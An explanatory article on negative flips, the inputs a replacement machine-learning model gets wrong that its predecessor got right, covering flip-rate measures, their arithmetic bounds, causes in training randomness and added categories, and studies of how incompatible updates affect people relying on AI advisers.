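# Negative flips and backward-compatible training when AI models are updated

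## What a negative flip is and how it is counted

A negative flip is an input that one version of a machine-learning model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. Developers replace models often, since more training data, a larger network or a better training recipe usually reduces the total number of mistakes. But the new model rarely keeps every correct answer, and a higher average score doesn't reveal the ones it lost. Since the late 2010s, researchers in image recognition, language processing and human-AI teamwork have studied how to count negative flips and how to train or deploy new models to avoid them.

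A recent update of Gemini Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller language models, is a typical case of negative flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive versions of the model as graders of search results, using the same prompt (named UMBRELA) for each. The model reads a query and a passage and grades the passage's relevance from 0 to 3, and the grade counts as correct only if it matches a human assessor's. Going from version 3.1 to 3.5 raised the share of correct grades from 46.8% to 54.1% on a collection of passages from 2019, and from 58.8% to 62.0% on one from 2020. Yet over the two collections together, 5.7% of all passages went from a correct grade to a wrong one, which is roughly a tenth of the passages that 3.1 had graded correctly.

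Individual flips can look odd. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 with its successor Qwen3, two language models that anyone can download. Qwen3 was about four percentage points more accurate on average across the paper's tests. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen3 answered the howler monkey. In a school arithmetic problem, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly gave the weekly income as $7,425, but Qwen3 gave $2,925, the result of counting one weekday instead of five.

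### Models, test sets and updates

A model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a question, and returns an output. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs on example inputs are close to the desired ones. An image classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label it knows, converts the logits into probabilities, and picks the most probable label. A language model computes probabilities for the next word, or fragment of a word, in the same way, and builds its answer piece by piece. Sheng and Lu always took the highest-scoring fragment, so each model had one fixed answer to each question. Many systems in use instead draw the next fragment at random according to the probabilities. Their answers can change without any update, so flips must be counted differently.

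Developers evaluate a model on a test set, a collection of inputs that were not used in training and have known correct answers. The error rate is the share of these inputs the model gets wrong, and accuracy is the share it gets right. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) suggest checking an update on either an ordinary development set or a set of critical use cases that the developer puts together. The choice matters because the check misses any flip on an input outside the set.

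The number of flips also depends on how answers are graded. Sheng and Lu matched the chosen option in multiple-choice questions, compared final numbers in mathematics and ran programs against tests. They excluded answers that hit the length limit, because a truncated answer would be marked wrong even if the model was about to get it right. Yu and colleagues had another model sort the flips they found across several Gemini Flash versions, and checked a sample of 50 by hand. In 4.6% of the flips under the UMBRELA prompt, the new model had broken the required output format, which made the grade unreadable or wrong. Such a model may not be any worse at judging relevance, but the effect is the same for software that has to read the grade. Refusals raise a similar question. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the idea of negative flips to a model that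 gains the option to decline questions it cannot answer, and counts a formerly correct answer that becomes an abstention as a loss.

Negative flips occur after both common ways of producing a new model, retraining from scratch and fine-tuning. Retraining from scratch starts with random parameters and repeats the whole training process, often with more data or a different network design. Fine-tuning starts from the parameters of an existing model and trains them further.

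A third technique, distillation, trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. It is common in this field because the old model can serve as the teacher of the new one. Plain distillation would pass on the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers, so Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, wanted the new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right. They used the term positive-congruent training for any procedure that aims to lower both the error rate and the number of negative flips. Both aims are necessary, because keeping an exact copy of the old model would eliminate negative flips without improving anything. Backward-compatible training has a narrower purpose. It applies to models that turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers used for search and matching, and it keeps the new model's embeddings comparable with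 those already stored from the old model.

Software engineers call it a "regression" when something that worked before an update no longer works, and the literature on model updates has adopted the term. It is unrelated to the statistical method, as Xie and colleagues clarify in a footnote.

### Four outcomes and one identity

Suppose a developer runs the old and the new model on the same 1,000 test inputs. The old model gets 800 right and the new one gets 850. Each input falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the old model got it right and whether the new one did.

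| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 760 | 40 (negative flips) | 800 |
| **Old model wrong** | 90 (positive flips) | 110 | 200 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The 90 positive flips are inputs that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. The accuracies, 80% and 85%, appear only in the margins of the table. They don't determine the four cells, so counting flips requires both models' answers to each input.

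The margins do restrict the cells, however. The old model's errors consist of the positive flips and the inputs that both models get wrong (90 + 110 = 200). The new model's errors consist of the negative flips and those same shared failures (40 + 110 = 150). Subtracting the first sum from the second cancels the shared failures, and dividing by the number of inputs leaves

new error rate − old error rate = negative flip rate − positive flip rate,

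where both flip rates are shares of all test inputs. In the example, 15% − 20% = 4% − 9%.

A small gain in accuracy can thus be the difference between two much larger numbers. Xie and colleagues replaced the language model BERT-base with the larger BERT-large on a task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose by 0.35 points, while 2.82% of the question pairs flipped negatively. On a test set of about 40,000 pairs, that is some 1,130 pairs newly wrong and 1,270 newly right, a net improvement of about 140.

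### What to divide by

The most common measure is the negative flip rate (NFR), which Yan and colleagues define as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test inputs. In the example, it is 4%. The conditional NFR divides instead by the number of inputs the old model got right. It is 5% in the example, and it better reflects the experience of someone who relied on those answers.

Neither number is easy to compare across tasks, because a model with a 40% error rate can have many more negative flips than one with a 2% error rate. Yan and colleagues therefore introduced the relative NFR, which divides the NFR by the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent. That expected rate is (1 − old error rate) × new error rate, or 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% in the example. The observed rate of 4% is a third of that, so the relative NFR is 33%. Dividing the conditional NFR by the new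 error rate (5% / 15%) gives the same figure and is easier to interpret, because it compares the new model's error rate on inputs the old model got right with its error rate on all inputs. Models tend to err on the same inputs, so values well below 100% are normal. When Yan and colleagues replaced the 18-layer image classifier ResNet-18 with the 50-layer ResNet-50, the error rate on a standard set of photographs fell from 30.24% to 25.85%. The NFR was 4.89%, against about 18% expected for independent errors, so the relative NFR was 27%.

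Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) dealt with the same difficulty more simply in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*. They divide the NFR by the new model's error rate to get the negative flip impact, which is the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. In the example, 40 of the 150 errors are negative flips, or 27%.

A fifth measure is the compatibility score, which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) defined in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example it is 760 of 800, or 95%, which equals 100% minus the conditional NFR. They remark that the score will be 0 if all the errors are new, but this is not true in general. If the new model in the example made only 10 errors, all on inputs that the old model got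 right, the score would be 790/800, or about 99%. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) recognized the danger in such cases in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*. They renamed the score "backward trust compatibility" and added "backward error compatibility", the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, which equals 100% minus the negative flip impact. In the 10-error case this second score is 0, which reveals the problem that the first score misses.

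| Measure | Calculation in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate (NFR) | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Conditional NFR | 40 / 800 | 5% |
| Relative NFR | 4% / (80% × 15%) | 33% |
| Negative flip impact | 40 / 150 | 27% |
| Compatibility score (backward trust compatibility) | 760 / 800 | 95% |
| Backward error compatibility | 110 / 150 | 73% |

The choice of measure and the unit of counting can both change how an update is judged. Cai and colleagues replaced one parsing program with another. These programs find, for each word in a sentence, the word on which it grammatically depends. Counted by whole sentences, the update had an NFR of 3.84% and a negative flip impact of 11%. Counted by single words, the same update had a lower NFR, 2.14%, but a higher impact, 26%. A sentence counts as wrong if any word in it is wrong, so about 34% of sentences were wrong, compared with about 8%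 of words, and the flips made up a smaller share of the sentence errors than of the word errors.

Papers also use the terms inconsistently. Sheng and Lu use "NFR" for the conditional rate. Yu and colleagues describe their rate as the percentage of the older model's correct grades that the newer one loses, but their numbers are consistent only as percentages of all grades. The two rates are close when the old model is accurate, as with the 4% and 5% in the example, but not when it is weak. Yu and colleagues' rate for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, two versions of Meta's language model, is 6.7%, not far from the 5.7% for Gemini Flash Lite. But Llama 3 gave the correct grade in only about 23% of cases, so 6.7% of all grades means that Llama 3.1 got more than a quarter of the cases Llama 3 had graded correctly wrong.

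### How far accuracy restricts the count

The two error rates do not determine the number of negative flips, but they confine it to a range. For the lower end, rearrange the identity: the NFR equals the rise in the error rate plus the positive flip rate. Positive flips cannot be fewer than none, so the NFR is at least as large as the rise in the error rate, and of course never below zero. For the upper end, a negative flip is by definition an input that the old model got right and also an input that the new model gets wrong. There can be no more of them than there are inputs of either sort. Together:

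max(0, new error rate − old error rate) ≤ NFR ≤ min(old accuracy, new error rate).

Any NFR in this range is possible, because the other three cells of the two-by-two table then follow by subtraction and none of them is negative. An improvement from 80% to 85% on 1,000 inputs could mean 50 corrections and no losses, or 200 corrections and 150 losses, in which case the two models never fail on the same input.

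An accuracy gain is a very poor guide to how many negative flips came with it, but the share of negative flips cannot exceed the new model's error rate. Only a new model that makes no errors is certain to cause none. Yan and colleagues found an NFR of about 3% for the step from AlexNet to ResNet-152, although ResNet-152 made far fewer errors. The error rate also doesn't determine which cases flip. Bansal and colleagues describe a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital, and who has learned over a year that it is dependable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces this version, which is 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but whose errors happen to concern the elderly. At most 2% of all patients can be negative flips here, but if one patient in ten is elderly, the new version could be wrong about one in five elderly patients.

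The identity and the bounds also help check published numbers. For the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini under the UMBRELA prompt, Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0%, which they describe as a share of the predecessor's correct judgements. The share of correct grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on the 2019 collection and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the 2020 one. For the share to fall that much, at least 35% of the older model's correct grades must have turned wrong, so 28.0% cannot be the conditional rate. It makes sense as a share of all grades, in which case GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right.

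The same arithmetic explains their comparison of upgrades with downgrades. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 gives a negative flip rate of 6.7%, and moving back gives 21.8%. They conclude that older models are a poor choice as cheap substitutes. The advice is sensible, but the asymmetry follows from the gain in accuracy. A downgrade's negative flips are the upgrade's positive flips, so the difference between the two rates, 15.1 points, must equal that gain. It does lie between the gains of 13.0 and 16.9 points on the two collections.

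### Churn, forgetting and a falling average

Churn is the share of inputs on which two versions give different predictions, whether or not either is right. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. In the best case, the successor corrects 1% of the inputs and changes nothing else. In the worst case, it corrects 10% and gets wrong another 9% that the first classifier got right, so churn is 19%. With only two possible labels, every changed prediction goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so churn is the sum of the two flip rates (13% in the example with 1,000 inputs). With more than two, the new model can also replace one wrong label with another. If it did so on all 110 inputs that both models get wrong in that example, churn would reach 24% with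 the same 40 negative flips. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, since two models that disagree cannot both be right.

Unlike negative flips, churn can be measured without knowing the correct answers. If a lender's old model would approve an applicant and its new model rejects her, the change is churn. It is also a negative flip only if she would have repaid, which the lender will never find out because it refused the loan. In fields where a decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome, churn may be the only one of the two that can be measured. The terms are also sometimes mixed. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) uses "predictive churn" only for newly wrong answers, which are negative flips.

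Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new tasks one after another. Srivastava and colleagues separate it from their own subject because the task in an ordinary update stays the same, and Cai and colleagues add that the new model has full access to the old data. In one experiment by Yan and colleagues, the task changed but the new model still had the old data. Their old model had learned to recognise 500 kinds of object and the new one 1,000, including the original 500. On photographs of the original 500 kinds, the error rate rose from 19.30% to 23.65%, with an NFR of 8.05%. The new model had not forgotten anything, because it trained from scratch on all the old photographs as well as the new ones and had no earlier skill to lose, but it had more wrong labels to choose from. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) traces such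 flips to shrinking margins. As classes are added, the correct label's lead over its nearest rival gets smaller, and a slight shift is then enough to overturn a prediction that used to be safe.

In some studies, the terms "forgetting" and "negative flip" both apply. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports what happens to a language model's other knowledge after a developer trains a few new facts into it. The procedure selects facts one to five steps away from the changed ones, keeps those the model answered correctly before the training, and asks the same questions again afterwards. The share that the model now gets wrong is called "Flip Rate (Forgetting)", and it is a conditional NFR. Another 50 questions on unrelated subjects serve as a control, because a model that the training had damaged as a whole would fail on those too. Even here, forgetting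 is a process in the training of a single model, while a negative flip is a difference between two finished versions, whatever its cause.

Negative flips are also distinct from a drop in the average score, which many people would call a regression too. By the lower bound, a drop always involves at least as many negative flips as the net loss, but negative flips can also occur without a drop. When Xie and colleagues replaced BERT-base with ELECTRA, another language model of similar design, on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, accuracy was 86.03% before and after. The NFR was 5.39%, or about 22 of some 400 sentence pairs, so exactly as many pairs must have flipped from wrong to right.

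The same update can raise or lower average accuracy depending on the prompt. GPT-5 Mini did far worse than GPT-4o Mini under the UMBRELA prompt. Yu and colleagues also tried EXAM, a prompt that has the model rate how well a passage answers a fixed list of questions and derives the grade from those ratings. Under EXAM, the same update raised the share of correct grades from 39.0% to 45.1% on the 2019 collection and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the 2020 one, but 11.5% of all grades still went from right to wrong.

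## Why a more accurate model makes mistakes its predecessor did not

Negative flips appear even when the old and new models differ only by chance. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier, that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and both reached 78.3% accuracy on its 50,000 evaluation photographs. Yet they differed on 10.4% of those photographs. Yan and colleagues assume that half of these differences are negative flips, which gives a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no gain in accuracy.

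That split is exact only if the 10.4% leaves out the photographs that both copies get wrong in different ways. If it includes them, the NFR is lower. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* gives the figures needed to do this calculation properly for a smaller network, ResNet-v2-50. Over ten training runs, its accuracy on ImageNet was about 76%, and two runs disagreed on 15.2% of the images on average. They disagreed on 5.9% of the images that one run classified correctly and on 44.8% of those it misclassified. The 5.9% is a conditional NFR, because any answer that differs from a correct one is wrong. Multiplying it by the accuracy gives an NFR of 4.5%. Positive flips account for another 4.5% of the images, and on the remaining 6.3% one wrong label replaces another. By the same calculation, the NFR is 2.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and 8.4% on the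 harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

Large improvements in accuracy reduce the negative flip rate (NFR) but do not eliminate it. The NFR from AlexNet to ResNet-152 is 3%, which means that the much weaker AlexNet correctly classifies about one in seven of the photographs that ResNet-152 gets wrong. Yan and colleagues compared many pairs of publicly available networks and found an NFR above zero for every pair, whether the new network was better or worse than the old one.

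### Different models with the same error rate

Training minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the model does on the training examples. For a classifier, the loss is usually the average, over all examples, of a penalty that grows as the probability the model gives the correct label falls. Training starts from random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the penalty on one small batch of examples at a time. It ends when the average is low and further steps barely reduce it.

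A large network has many millions of parameters, and many different settings of them give about the same low average loss. According to Yan and colleagues, the network's design, the training method, the data and the starting parameters determine which setting a training run reaches. These settings have similar average error but fail on different examples. The loss doesn't take the old model's answers into account, so a setting that fails on a group of photographs the old model got right has about the same loss as one that fails on an equally large group the old model got wrong.

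*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* measures how much chance in training changes a model's predictions on CIFAR-10. Five training runs of a small network, with different starting parameters and a different order of training examples, disagreed on 8.0% of the test images. Disagreement fell to 5.7% when only the starting parameters were fixed, and to 7.9% when only the order was fixed. Fixing both removed all disagreement on an ordinary processor. On the graphics processors that most developers use for training, whose arithmetic varies slightly from run to run, 3.7% remained, and the runs' parameters diverged within 100 steps. Accuracy stayed close to 92% throughout. Since even these small differences change several per cent of the answers, an update that alters the data or the design will almost certainly do so too.

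A little probability shows how the flips depend on the inputs. For a given input, let p be the probability that a training run with fresh random numbers produces a model that gets it wrong. Two independent runs then produce a negative flip on that input with probability (1 − p) × p, so over a whole test set

expected error rate = average of p,
expected NFR = average of p × (1 − p).

Suppose that out of 1,000 inputs, a network always gets 700 right, always gets 140 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 160 in any training run. Each run has an error rate of about 22%, and replacing one run with another produces about 40 negative flips, a quarter of the 160. If a better design always gets the 140 right and leaves the rest unchanged, the error rate drops to about 8%. There are still about 40 negative flips, because they come from the 160 uncertain inputs, which the new design did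 not affect.

The formula also gives a minimum for the share of inputs that a network gets right in some runs and wrong in others. Since p × (1 − p) is never more than a quarter, this share must be at least four times the NFR. When Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet, the error rates were 30.24% and 30.29% and the NFR was 6.44%. So for at least a quarter of the photographs, whether ResNet-18 gets the answer right depends on the run. The relative NFR was 30%. It would have been 100% if every photograph had been equally difficult, but most photographs are either easy or hard in every run.

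Longer training reduces negative flips only as far as it lowers the error rate. Yan and colleagues found that the relative NFR fell along with the new model's errors during training. Flips also occurred on the training photographs, at a higher rate than on the held-out ones.

### Flips by type of update

Most real updates change the network's design, the training data or both. Yan and colleagues measured flip rates for these cases on ImageNet, without using any method to reduce flips. In the table, the positive flip rate comes from the identity in the previous section, and the last column is the negative flip impact.

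| Update | Old error | New error | NFR | Positive flip rate | Negative flip impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% | 21% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% | 18% |
| Same network, twice the images per category | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% | 17% |
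| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, and twice the images | 35.34% | 23.81% | 3.56% | 15.09% | 15% |
| 500 categories to 1,000 (tested on the original 500) | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% | 3.70% | 34% |

Apart from the update that adds categories, retraining the same network produced the most negative flips. A better successor has a lower probability of error on most inputs, so it causes fewer negative flips. But the reduction is modest, and even when the error rate fell by a third, 15% of the new model's errors were on photographs that the old one had classified correctly. The paper gives one figure per update without a margin of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point between updates may not mean much.

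Text models follow a similar pattern. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a model already trained on a large body of English text, for each task in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Fine-tuning it again with a different random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run, gave an average NFR of 4.31% over seven tasks. Replacing it with BERT-large, which has three times as many parameters, gave 4.57%. The larger model was about one and a half points more accurate on average, but switching to it caused negative flips at nearly the same rate as retraining the old model.

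Xie and colleagues put the largest effect of the seed at 3.56%, although their own results include 4.17% on a test of paraphrases and 11.43% on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another. These tests have only about 400 and 300 examples. On RTE the retrained model also happened to be four points less accurate, and because the NFR cannot be lower than the drop in accuracy, that drop accounts for at least four of the 11.43 points.

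They also conclude that changing a model's design or its pre-training, the general training that comes before fine-tuning, often causes more negative flips than changing the random seed. ALBERT, which has a different design from BERT, had more on all four tasks for which they give detailed results. Its negative flip rate reached 10.74% on judging whether sentences are grammatical, but it was also 6.33 points less accurate on that task than the BERT-base it replaced, so more than half of those flips were unavoidable. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design and better pre-training, had fewer negative flips than the seed change on the two largest tests (1.98% against 2.32%, and 2.64% against 3.56%). Whether the new model is better on the inputs in question matters more than the size of the change.

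Parsing shows the same pattern. Cai and colleagues retrained two types of parser with new seeds. The first, which scores every possible link between words and picks the best tree, had an NFR of 1.55% by words and 3.67% by whole sentences. The second, which builds the tree step by step, had an NFR of 1.64% by words and 3.44% by sentences. Switching from the first type to the second, the update described earlier, adds about half a point by words and very little by sentences. They also tested a model that turns requests to a voice assistant into a structured form the software can act on. Adding the last fifth of the training data to the larger version of this model raised its accuracy from 86.86% to 86.97%. The updated model got 2.61% of the requests wrong that the old one had got right, and 2.72% right that the old one had got wrong.

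Adding more data over repeated updates does not reliably reduce negative flips either. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) studied active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples that people should label next and the developer retrains the model after each round. Accuracy rose from round to round on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the negative flip rate between successive rounds fell on CIFAR-10 and rose on CIFAR-100. Within CIFAR-100, the rate fell when they kept only 5 or 20 of the categories and rose with 50 or 100. It also rose when they made some categories rare in the training data but common in the test data. They explain that when there are few examples per category, each new batch can move the boundaries between categories considerably.

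That is plausible, but they did not test it, and part of the rise may come from the measure itself. The NFR cannot exceed the old model's accuracy. A model that has seen only a few examples of each of 100 categories has few correct answers to lose, and it has more to lose as it improves from round to round. The conditional NFR would separate the two effects, but they did not report it.

### Starting from the old model's weights

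If flips come from runs that end in different places, then starting the new model where the old one ended should prevent them. It does reduce them somewhat. (The parameters of a neural network are mostly weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its signals, and the literature uses the two words almost interchangeably.)

Starting from the same pre-trained weights does little by itself to reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two models from the same ImageNet weights to identify plant and animal species in photographs. The NFR between them was 7.77% and the relative NFR was 32%, about the same as the 30% for the two ResNet-18s that began from different random weights. The BERT models in Xie and colleagues' comparison of seeds also shared pre-trained weights and still had negative flips.

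Starting from the old model itself is a stronger condition. Yan and colleagues tested it in an appendix by repeating two of the updates in the table. With twice the images per category, fine-tuning the old model instead of training from scratch lowered the NFR from 3.98% to 3.28% but raised the error rate from 23.65% to 24.92%. The published relative NFRs, 19.47% from scratch and 18.42% with fine-tuning, make the benefit look negligible, but the first does not match the paper's own formula, which gives about 23.6%. In the update from 500 to 1,000 categories, fine-tuning lowered the NFR only from 8.05% to 7.96% and raised the error rate to 25.31%.

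In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) found larger benefits on text. They used three sets of short texts: requests to a voice assistant, questions to a bank, and news articles sorted by topic. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on part of the training data. When more data arrived, they either fine-tuned the pre-trained model again on all the data or continued from the old model. The results are averages over ten seeds.

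| Text set | Old accuracy | New accuracy, from pre-trained weights | NFR | New accuracy, from old model | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 81.8% | 83.4% | 3.3% | 83.2% | 2.8% |
| Banking | 82.8% | 86.2% | 3.0% | 86.3% | 1.6% |
| News | 85.0% | 88.0% | 3.4% | 88.3% | 2.4% |

Here, continuing training from the old model caused no meaningful loss of accuracy. It nearly halved the negative flips on the banking questions, but some remained on every dataset. When the update also added new categories, continuing from the old model lowered the negative flip rate (NFR) on two of the datasets. On the news articles, however, the NFR was 4.2% when training continued from the old model and 3.5% when it started over. The margins of error overlap, so one can conclude at most that the old weights did not help there.

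To see why starting from the old weights usually helps, Schumann and colleagues mapped the loss around the voice-assistant models' weights. The model that continued training from the old weights stayed in the same low-loss region as the old model. The one that started again from the pre-trained weights ended up three times as far from the old model, in a different low-loss region with higher loss in between. The NFR was lowest near the old model and rose with distance. But the weights have to move for the model to learn from the new data, and moving them changes some answers that were right. Because the old weights serve only as a starting point, nothing in the rest of training holds the new model to the old model's correct answers.

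### Adding categories

The update from 500 to 1,000 categories differs from the others because accuracy on the original categories falls. By the lower bound, this loss accounts for at least 4.35 of the 8.05 points of negative flip rate (NFR). The other 3.70 points match the rate of positive flips, as they would if the update had only reshuffled errors.

Adding new labels can by itself cause negative flips but not positive ones. Suppose the new model kept the same logits as the old model for the 500 original labels and gained 500 more labels. On a photograph that the old model got right, one of the new labels might now score highest, which would be a negative flip. On a photograph that the old model got wrong, the wrong label that beat the correct one would still outscore it, so a positive flip would be impossible. Real retraining also changes the old logits, so it produces flips of both kinds.

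*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* includes a case close to this thought experiment. The old model was a vision transformer, a type of image network, that had already learned general features from ImageNet. The update from 50 to all 100 categories of CIFAR-100 changed only its last layer, which computes the logits. The error rate on the old categories rose from 13.28% to 19.44%, with an NFR of 7.08%. The drop in accuracy makes 6.16 points of that NFR unavoidable, and positive flips offset the other 0.92 points.

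In the same paper's other experiments, which train the whole network from scratch, a smaller share of the negative flips is unavoidable. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the error rate on the old categories rose from 33.27% to 40.40% and the NFR was 14.04%, so the lost accuracy made about half of the flips unavoidable. On ImageNet, the error rate rose from 25.55% to 28.40% and the NFR was 9.15%, so less than a third were unavoidable. When the successor was the larger ResNet-50, the error rate on ImageNet's old categories fell to 22.32%. The change in error rate therefore required no negative flips, but the NFR was still 6.14%.

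Adding a category causes the most new errors when it resembles an existing one. In the paper's example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 reduces each image to two numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. Before the update, the cat images formed a compact group well inside the cat region. After the update added dogs, some cat images fell on the dog side of the boundary.

How severe such an update looks also depends on the test set. Schumann and colleagues included texts from the new categories in theirs, and the old model got all of these wrong because it had no label for them. On the news articles, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 87.9% when a fourth topic was added to the first three, and the NFR was 3.5%. All the negative flips were on the three old topics, which make up three quarters of the test set, so the rate on those topics was about 4.7%. The rise in overall accuracy isn't enough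 to determine whether the new model got better or worse at the old topics.

### Whether flips are only the hard inputs

Negative flips tend to be borderline cases, but the evidence suggests that developers could not reliably find them in advance by looking for inputs on which the old model was unsure. Two runs of ResNet-v2-50 were nearly eight times as likely to disagree on an image that one of them had got wrong as on one it had got right. Yan and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each ImageNet photograph from a group of separately trained ResNet-18s and compared negative flips with all other photographs. The flips tended towards high uncertainty, but the two distributions overlapped so much that uncertainty did not clearly separate them.

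Even a perfect measure of uncertainty could identify only which inputs are prone to flipping, because chance in the two training runs decides which of them flip. Suppose the probability p that a training run produces a model that classifies a certain photograph correctly is one half. The photograph is then as uncertain as it can be, yet the chance that it flips negatively in a given update is only one in four. It is equally likely to flip positively, and half the time both models are right or both are wrong.

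Easy inputs also produce negative flips because there are so many of them. In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose that each of the 700 reliable ones instead has a 2% chance of an error in any run. They would add about 14 negative flips to the 40 from the toss-ups, so about a quarter of all negative flips would be on inputs that the network nearly always gets right.

A photograph flips only if its logits change enough to reverse the order of two labels. If the correct label led a rival in the old model and trails it in the new one, the gap between their logits has changed by the old lead plus the new deficit. In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained several ResNet-18s to tell Labrador retrievers from French bulldogs and plotted the two logits of each test photograph before and after an update. Some negative flips began close to the boundary between the breeds, as expected, but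 others began far from it and crossed because the logits had changed by a large amount.

They then trained 256 ResNet-18s on the full ImageNet with different seeds. For the individual photographs they examined, the logits varied between seeds in roughly a bell curve. A photograph's risk of a negative flip therefore depends on the correct label's average lead and how much that lead varies between runs. A single model's confidence reflects the lead in only one run, and that lead may have been unusually large. Zhao and colleagues found that the label the new model wrongly prefers usually had one of the higher logits in the old model too, though not always the second highest.

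Sheng and Lu likewise find that the old model's low confidence explains only some of the flips in language models, and fewer of them as the tasks get harder.

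## Compatibility with what was built around the old model: users, software and stored embeddings

In the literature on model updates, "backward compatible" can mean that the new model keeps the old model's correct answers, so that it causes few negative flips. It can also mean that data the old model produced, above all stored embeddings, still work with the new one. A new model can be compatible in one sense but not the other. Negative flips hurt the users and programs that relied on the lost answers, and they may go unnoticed for some time because the system still runs and its average score has gone up. If stored embeddings stop working, searches fail outright, and the operator has to recompute the stored data before the new model is of any use.

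### People who have learned when to trust a model

People who work with an imperfect AI adviser gradually learn where it goes wrong. Bansal and colleagues call this knowledge the user's mental model, and they define two kinds of compatible update. An update is locally compatible with a user if the new model is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. It is globally compatible if it causes no negative flips. A globally compatible update is therefore locally compatible with every user, though any one user needs only local compatibility.

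To find out what happens when an update breaks a user's mental model, researchers built a web game and hired workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In each round the worker sees a box-like object, and an adviser named Marvin labels it defective or not defective. The worker can accept the label or press "compute", which always gives the right answer. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The game assigns the true labels at random, so workers can't learn to judge the objects themselves. But Marvin's errors follow a rule about visible features, such as being wrong about every blue square, and workers can learn the rule from their winnings and losses.

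Marvin is right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer earns an average of 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents a round, the same as always computing. A worker who knows the rule accepts Marvin's answer on everything except blue squares and earns an average of 3.2 cents a round.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rises to 85%. For one group of workers, its error rule stays the same. For a second group, the update is compatible and only removes errors, so Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For a third group, the new rule makes Marvin wrong about objects it used to get right. The compatible update raised workers' earnings. The incompatible update disrupted workers' play and left them earning less than workers whose adviser had not changed, even though their adviser was more accurate. Their earnings settled once they had learned the new rule.

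The payoffs explain how a gain in accuracy can lower a team's performance. A worker who knew the new rule perfectly would earn 3.4 cents a round, which is 0.2 cents more than before, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single wrong label costs 16 cents, more than that entire gain. If all of Marvin's new errors fall on objects he used to get right, a worker who sticks to the old rule accepts correct labels in 65% of rounds and wrong ones in 15%, and earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round. After a compatible update, the same worker would still earn 3.2 cents a round. Corrections are worth little at first because they fall on cases that people have already learned to check, whereas people accept the new errors without checking.

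The size of the effect depends on the penalty, which Bansal and colleagues set high to imitate high-stakes work. Outside the game, experts can sometimes see for themselves that advice is wrong. But the errors of real models rarely fit a rule as simple as "blue squares". Bansal and colleagues found that workers have more trouble learning error rules that are longer or partly random, so relearning after a real update would probably take longer than it did in the game.

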